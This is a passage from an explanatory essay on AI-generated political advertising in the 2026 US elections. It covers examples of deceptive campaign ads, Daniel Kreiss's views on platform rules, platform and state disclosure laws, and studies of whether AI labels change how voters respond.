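The study left out video, where AI became much more noticeable in 2026. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an estimate from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, that campaigns and groups had spent nearly $80 million to broadcast AI ads in the 2026 cycle. In *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026), NPR reported that many candidates were using AI to flatter themselves and make their opponents look bad, with unclear effects on turnout.

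One stark example comes from North Carolina, Kreiss's own state. In October 2026 the National Republican Congressional Committee, the party's campaign arm for the US House, paid for an ad against Jamie Ager, the Democrat running in the 11th district. The campaign of his Republican opponent, Jennifer Balkcom, authorised it. In *AI, Political Attack Ads, and the Erosion of Trust*, Bitzer (2026) describes how the ad reuses the opening of Ager's own commercial but adds a pride flag behind him and drag queens in the crowd, so that he appears to be hosting a "drag queen barn dance".

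The ad is based on a real event. On 4 May 2019, Ager's farm, Hickory Nut Gap, hosted a six-hour costume festival that was open to the public. The organisers invited people to "put on your fairy wings or Vader helmet" and held separate costume contests for children and for everyone aged 13 or over. The ad cites an October 2026 article in Breitbart, a right-wing news site, that focused on drag performers at the festival. But the ad shows a barn dance hosted by the candidate instead of a public festival, and one of the people it depicts said she had never met Ager.

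The Raleigh News & Observer found no AI disclaimer in the ad, and North Carolina had no law requiring one. Bitzer says only that the ad "appears" to use AI. If it does, it is a deepfake even in the narrow sense. The committee could have staged something similar with actors and an editor, so AI probably saved it time and money more than it made a new kind of attack possible. Republicans were already running many ads on transgender issues that autumn.

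The ad suggests that campaigns don't limit AI to back-office work. By late 2026 a national party committee was willing to use what looked like unlabelled AI video in one of the most competitive races in the state. The ad also shows how organisations still matter when the tools are cheap, because the committee paid for it. Bitzer thought Republicans hoped to mobilise their own voters, who were lagging in early voting, and wrote before election day that the ad's effect was not yet known.

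By contrast, the misleading part of another North Carolina ad was its voiceover, not its AI video. Michael Lee, a Republican state senator, ran a video of his opponent, the yoga teacher Jessica Bichler, twisted into an impossible pose, with a jokey disclaimer about the use of AI. Lee told WHQR's *Sunday Edition* (2026) that "the line is deception" and that nobody would take the image for a real event, which seems right. But the voiceover claimed that groups wanting to defund the police supported Bichler. When WHQR asked for evidence, Lee sent a screenshot of a web search, and the station judged the claim probably false.

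Other uses in the state were less sinister. Sheppard (2026), in *The 5 Scariest Uses of AI in N.C. Politics This Election*, called them "mostly weird, wild, or ham-handed".

### The case that AI will transform campaigning

Many campaign professionals expect much more than this. Ben Haynes, a partner at the firm Elevate Strategies, told Deseret News (2026) that change was coming "faster than most people in this business are prepared for". Pazzanese (2026), in *You like Ike. But AI will help campaigns figure how to ensure*, reported on a Harvard event where two veteran strategists argued this in detail. Doug Sosnik, who advised Bill Clinton, compared 2028 with 1960, the first election in which television was decisive, and said, "It'll be the first AI campaign." People had already given that title to 2024, and Sheppard described 2026 as the first election since generative AI came into wide use.

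Sara Fagen worked on the 2004 Bush campaign, which helped pioneer microtargeting, the practice of sending different messages to small groups of voters chosen from data about them. She expects AI to extend this to individual voters: "your target audience of 20 million people will get 20 million different campaigns." She thought this would probably not happen in 2028 but perhaps at the election after that. Sosnik and Fagen also expect AI to make ads faster and cheaper to produce, and to let pollsters test messages on simulated groups of voters who are hard to reach by phone.

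Generative AI has already made campaign ads cheaper. The idea of 20 million campaigns, each tailored to one voter, is more doubtful. A campaign would need good data on each voter, and in the experiments on chatbots, adapting an argument to the individual added little to its effect. In the 2025 AAPC survey, 41% of consultants expected AI to transform campaigns fundamentally, while 54% called it a useful tool that would not do so.

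A better argument that AI will transform campaigns is that it can now write software. In the 2026 survey, 21% of consultants said they used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that writes software on request, and 10% used OpenAI's equivalent, Codex. If a small firm can build its own voter database with these tools, having fewer engineers will matter less. So far, only 13% of consultants count coding or building tools among the most valuable things AI does for them, down from 15% the year before.

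## What platforms and governments should do about AI in political advertising

Kreiss has written much more about how platforms should handle political speech than about AI, and he has mostly addressed companies rather than governments. In 2019 he worried that a platform was restricting political ads too much. By 2023 he thought platforms were doing too little about politicians who lie about elections. He has no known public position on laws or platform policies that require labels on ads made or altered by AI.

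### The case against banning political ads

Twitter announced in 2019 that it would stop running political ads. Kreiss and Matt Perault, a former public policy director at Facebook, called this a mistake in *Four Ways to Fix Social Media's Political Ads Problem* (The New York Times, 2019). They accepted that powerful people use ads to inflame voters or discourage them from voting, but thought a ban would hurt the wrong candidates.

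Kreiss and Perault's main example was President Trump's account. Suppose Trump tweets that an opponent is corrupt. This organic (unpaid) post reaches his enormous following. The opponent can tweet a denial, but it will mostly reach people who already follow the opponent. Twitter's ban on political ads stopped the opponent from paying to show the denial to other voters, but did not reduce Trump's reach. Kreiss and Perault saw a similar imbalance on issues, since oil companies could still promote fossil fuels while environmental groups could not buy ads for a carbon tax.

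The argument is most convincing for little-known candidates. Kreiss and Perault cite research that found a wider range of candidates advertising on Facebook than on television, especially challengers and people running for lower offices. It is less convincing when the incumbent also has the larger advertising budget. Instead of a ban, they proposed four changes:

1. Platforms should stop letting political advertisers target people from uploaded lists that the platform can't inspect. They could refuse outside data altogether, or accept only lists they can verify, such as all of a party's registered voters in a district.
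2. They should limit the categories that political advertisers can target, such as ideology, race or location, where targeting undermines the platform's own stated goals.
3. They should let a verified rival campaign show its own ad to exactly the same audience, without learning who is in it.
4. They should donate their revenue from political ads to nonprofits and researchers working on election integrity, or spend it on their own election protections.

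The third idea could be useful against deepfakes, although Kreiss has not proposed it for that purpose. If a committee showed a fake video to 40,000 voters, its target could reply to the same 40,000. Unlike a label, which only discloses the use of AI, a reply can explain what really happened. But the target would have to pay for the reply, which might come too late if the fake appeared the weekend before the election. Replies also wouldn't help with a fake that spread through unpaid posts.

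### From stronger rules to retreat

Kreiss's later work is more concerned with lies about elections. In *Democratic decay* (2021), Kreiss and Bridget Barrett, a communication researcher, blamed political actors more than platforms for the decline of democracy, but thought platforms could still protect elections with strong policies and consistent enforcement. Kreiss and McGregor later assigned blame for polarization in much the same way.

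In *Looking to the Midterms*, Kreiss and Brooks (2022) examined how platform policies had changed since a CITAP report two years earlier. They compared the policies of Meta, Twitter, Reddit, YouTube and TikTok on protecting democratic processes and on manipulated media. The comparison covers written policies, so it is better evidence of what the companies promised than of what they enforced.

The companies had become more willing to act on election lies. Twitter had permanently suspended Trump after the January 6 attack, despite its usual exception for posts by world leaders, and Meta had suspended him for two years. YouTube's new rules prohibited claims that the 2020 election was stolen. Reddit still left most decisions to the moderators of each community. TikTok banned political ads but allowed some cause-based ads without a partisan motive. Kreiss and Brooks found it unclear how TikTok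 would judge motives.

Policies on manipulated media had changed less. Meta's policy did not cover parody or videos edited to omit words or change their order, so it could allow a cheap fake even though it barred some deepfakes.

The review made few recommendations, and mostly praised outside groups that track platforms' policies and ads. But it criticised Meta for ending ad targeting by race and religion in a "problematic color-blind way." This is in tension with the 2019 essay, which listed race among the categories that platforms might restrict. However, the essay also said that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, might have good reason to target Black voters in a registration drive. Kreiss seems to want rules that distinguish such drives from efforts to discourage Black people from voting. Those rules would be fairer than a blanket rule but much harder to enforce.

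By June 2023, Meta, YouTube and Twitter had all reinstated Trump, and YouTube had decided to allow false claims about the 2020 election. Kreiss and Barrett (2023) responded in *Platforms are Abandoning U.S. Democracy* by urging platforms to draw "a bright line" around disinformation meant to weaken elections, including lies about past ones, and to remove people who repeatedly spread such lies for political advantage. They argued that more speech would not solve the problem, because repetition makes people more likely to believe a falsehood, and fact-checks work less well on Republicans.

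If so, the paid replies that Kreiss favoured in 2019 may not do much good. He could answer that replies suit ordinary political arguments, while lies about whether votes count need to be removed, but he has not said this explicitly. The evidence he and Barrett cite for removing people shows that it shrinks their audiences, not that it changes anyone's beliefs. In 2023 their proposal would also have had companies ban the front-runner for a major party's presidential nomination, which is a lot of power to give a company, even if the politician is lying.

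Kreiss returned to the subject in a conference talk in June 2024, which the media scholar Axel Bruns summarized in notes titled *Tech Firms and Their Poor Performance as Democratic Gatekeepers* (Bruns, 2024). According to these notes, Kreiss argued that collective democratic rights should outweigh an individual's right to expression, and that platforms should hold political leaders to higher standards than other users. He thought platforms had retreated from moderation partly because moderating less is cheaper and avoids offending either party.

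### What this implies for AI ads

Kreiss's most direct known comment on AI ads came in a North Carolina community newspaper. In 2024 a group called Americans for Prosparody ran AI-generated ads against Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor. Its founder, Todd Stiefel, spent $2 million of his own money on them. The ads used a copy of Robinson's voice to repeat statements the group said he had really made, and one showed him on a bus beside the civil rights activist Rosa Parks. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Robinson faces novel attack from parody group backing AI satire ads*, the ads carried a full-screen notice in the first five seconds that the images and voice were not real.

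The Durham Voice's *The Proof is In the Points* (2024) reports Kreiss's view that AI itself is not bad, but the intentions behind it can be. He said bad actors also use "non-AI tactics, such as lies or stories about Haitian Immigrants eating pets," and called this "deeply unethical." The article does not report whether he thought the Robinson ads were acceptable or whether the law should have required the notice.

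Some further conclusions are inferences from his earlier work. He would probably oppose a ban on all AI ads, because it would take a cheap tool away from the challengers he wanted to protect in 2019. He would probably want the same rule for a deepfake and a cheap fake that tell the same lie, with the strictest treatment for lies about voting and election results. He would also want the rule to cover politicians' posts as well as the ads they buy.

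His view of government regulation is harder to guess. He thinks political leaders are the main source of election lies, which is a reason to restrain them, but also a reason to worry about giving officials power over their opponents' speech.

### The rules by late 2026

Platforms' rules on AI in politics differ mainly in whether they cover ads, ordinary posts or both. The table draws on States United's *Social Media Policies*, which describes the rules as of early 2025, and on a 2024 University of Illinois account of Google's rule.

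| Platform | Paid political ads | Rule on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Allowed, after authorisation | Advertisers must disclose photorealistic AI images, video or audio of real people or events |
| Google, including YouTube | Allowed, after verification | Ads must prominently disclose AI content that alters people or events |
| X | Allowed since 2023 | Advertisers must follow any disclosure laws that apply to them |
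| TikTok | Banned | Users must disclose realistic AI scenes and may not fake a public figure's endorsement |

When Google announced its rule in 2023, Harvard's Ash Center pointed out that videos on campaigns' own accounts faced almost no rules, even if other people shared them millions of times. Kreiss and Perault had seen a similar problem in Twitter's ban, because a politician with a large following can avoid ad rules by posting instead of buying ads. Meta reduced the gap in 2024 when it said it would label AI content that shows people doing things they did not do.

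Meta has moved further from Kreiss's position in other ways. In January 2025 it said it would replace its American fact-checkers with user-written notes. It prohibits ads that try to discredit an upcoming election, but States United found that it allowed ads claiming a past one was rigged. Kreiss and Barrett had asked for a rule that covered both kinds of ads.

It is also hard to check whether advertisers obey the disclosure rules. In CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections*, New York University researchers describe having to search Meta's and Google's ad archives by hand for a small grey line that read "digitally created", because the downloadable data left the labels out.

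Federal rules on AI in political ads are limited. In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission to apply its ban on fraudulent misrepresentation to AI, and the commission opened the request to public comment that August, as McKenzie reported. In September 2024 the commission declined to write a new rule and said the existing ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses. That ban concerns campaigns that pretend to speak for an opponent, so it may not cover an ad that openly names its sponsor but shows an opponent doing something that never happened.

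The Federal Communications Commission has banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. It has also considered rules for deepfakes in television and radio ads, according to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*.

States have done much more. By June 2026 at least 29 had laws on AI in campaign ads, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). Most require a label only if an ad shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do. Many apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, and many cover only content intended to harm a candidate. Spencer Pratt, a candidate in California, shared unlabelled AI videos of himself and his opponents in 2026. California law required him to label them only if he intended to hurt a candidate or deceive voters,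 and such intent is hard to prove.

Some of these laws may not survive in court. Texas and Minnesota ban election deepfakes outright, but R Street, a free-market think tank, considers the bans legally vulnerable after a court ruling on a similar California law. Laws that only require labels looked safer until September 2026, when federal judge Susan Watters ruled that Montana's was likely unconstitutional. That law required disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

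A former state legislator and his political action committee challenged Montana's anti-deepfakes law in a dispute over a political mailer. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock* that the judge found the law probably violated the First Amendment. But the ruling only stopped Montana from enforcing the law against those plaintiffs, according to O'Neil (2026) in *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*. Other states' laws are worded differently, but the ruling gives their opponents a useful precedent.

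### Labels, bans and free speech

The best argument for strict laws is that a last-minute deepfake leaves no time to debunk it, as Public Citizen's *Tracker* warns. The group also says that deepfake laws have had bipartisan support in every state that has passed one. But a court order would only help if it came very quickly, and small fines won't deter well-funded groups. Montana's maximum fine for a first violation is $500, while one group announced in June 2026 that it would spend six figures on a single AI ad in Texas.

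Free-speech critics object even to enforcing label requirements. R Street's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* argues that fines, court orders and prosecutions make the government police political speech. Montana's law allowed all three. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that people can still sue for defamation. That is a remedy for some victims, but a candidate who wins a year later has still had to campaign while the false ad circulated.

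Some people who want regulation also have objections. The privacy group EPIC criticised the Federal Communications Commission's proposed broadcast announcement because it would treat an AI-written jingle like a deepfake of an opponent. EPIC also raised the "liar's dividend", the advantage that dishonest people gain when they can dismiss real evidence as AI. Trump's false claim about Harris's crowd in Detroit is an example, and labels on AI ads would not have prevented it.

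Perault and Brennen (2023), in *A policy framework to govern the use of generative AI*, took a different approach, arguing that laws should target electoral harms rather than technologies, since it hardly matters whether somebody made a deceptive picture with AI or Photoshop. The framework is not Kreiss's, though Perault had co-written the 2019 essay and Scott Brennen had worked on Kreiss's staffing data. It came from UNC's Center on Technology Policy, which is separate from CITAP.

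They wanted Congress and the states to outlaw voter suppression and to fund the enforcement of civil rights law. They also proposed teaching people to recognise false content, creating public archives of political ads, and publishing accurate information in local races, where voters know less about the candidates. Pluribus News' *How to limit AI misuse in political ads* describes their proposal to make campaigns file copies of their ads with their finance reports.

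This approach seems better than a general rule about AI, and it is close to what Kreiss told the Durham newspaper. A ban on misleading people about voting would cover the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, as well as a similar call by a human impersonator. But it would not cover most of the attack ads people worry about. The ad against Jamie Ager, for example, misrepresented a candidate without telling anyone not to vote. A law against such ads would have to define which false portrayals of politicians are illegal, and it would face many of the same free-speech objections as a deepfake ban.

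### Whether labels help

Perault and Brennen wrote in 2023 that there was little evidence for AI labels. Later research suggests that labels do affect voters, but not always as lawmakers intended. Brennen, by then at New York University, led a team that tested different disclosures. "We saw AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI," he told Marketplace (*AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows*, 2024). Kuckuk (2025) of the National Conference of State Legislatures was more cautious, telling Vermont legislators that it was unclear whether labels worked, that the effects were small, and that the wording mattered.

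The AAPC Foundation, the charitable arm of the political consultants' trade body, also tested disclaimers by adding them to a mix of real and fake videos. FiftyPlusOne reports that viewers paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers but trusted those videos less. According to the Campaign Trend Podcast's *The Disclaimer Effect*, disclaimers also reduced trust in ads made by traditional means, and were least helpful to the voters who knew the least about AI.

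A label meant to help people tell real from fake has a serious problem if it makes them distrust both, because it then works mainly as a warning. The consultants' association has a reason to publicise such a result, since disclosure laws regulate the people it represents. Still, the finding about real videos is plausible, because Americans also dislike many harmless uses of AI.

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) measured that dislike in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, which reports three studies that together surveyed more than 7,600 Americans in 2024. In the first study, they asked 1,199 people about fifteen campaign uses of AI. About 72% were worried by deepfakes that attack an opponent, but 63% were also worried by AI writing and 54% by AI transcription. A label that says only that a campaign used AI could therefore put people off an honest ad.

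In the second study, 1,985 people read about one kind of AI use or, in a control group, about none. Reading about deceptive uses made people more worried and more likely to see a violation of campaign norms than reading about other uses did, but it did not lower their opinion of the parties. The third study tested this directly with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, some of whom read about deception by candidates from one party. Partisans disapproved when their own side did it, but they did not rate their party significantly lower. Opponents and independents didn't rate the offending party lower either.

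These studies used short written descriptions rather than labelled ads, so they don't show that labels fail. They also don't contradict Brennen's result, since a voter can think less of an unfamiliar candidate without changing their mind about a whole party. If that explains the difference, labels should matter most in local races. But the studies do suggest that voters can't be relied on to punish deception by themselves. Campaigns have a reason to leave labels off, because they may lose some trust by disclosing AI and may lose nothing by hiding it unless someone catches them. Almost none of the candidates whom Gueorguieva and colleagues studied disclosed their use of AI.

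Voters in the second study directed their disapproval at the technology instead. In the control group, 29% supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 38% of people who had read about deceptive campaigning.
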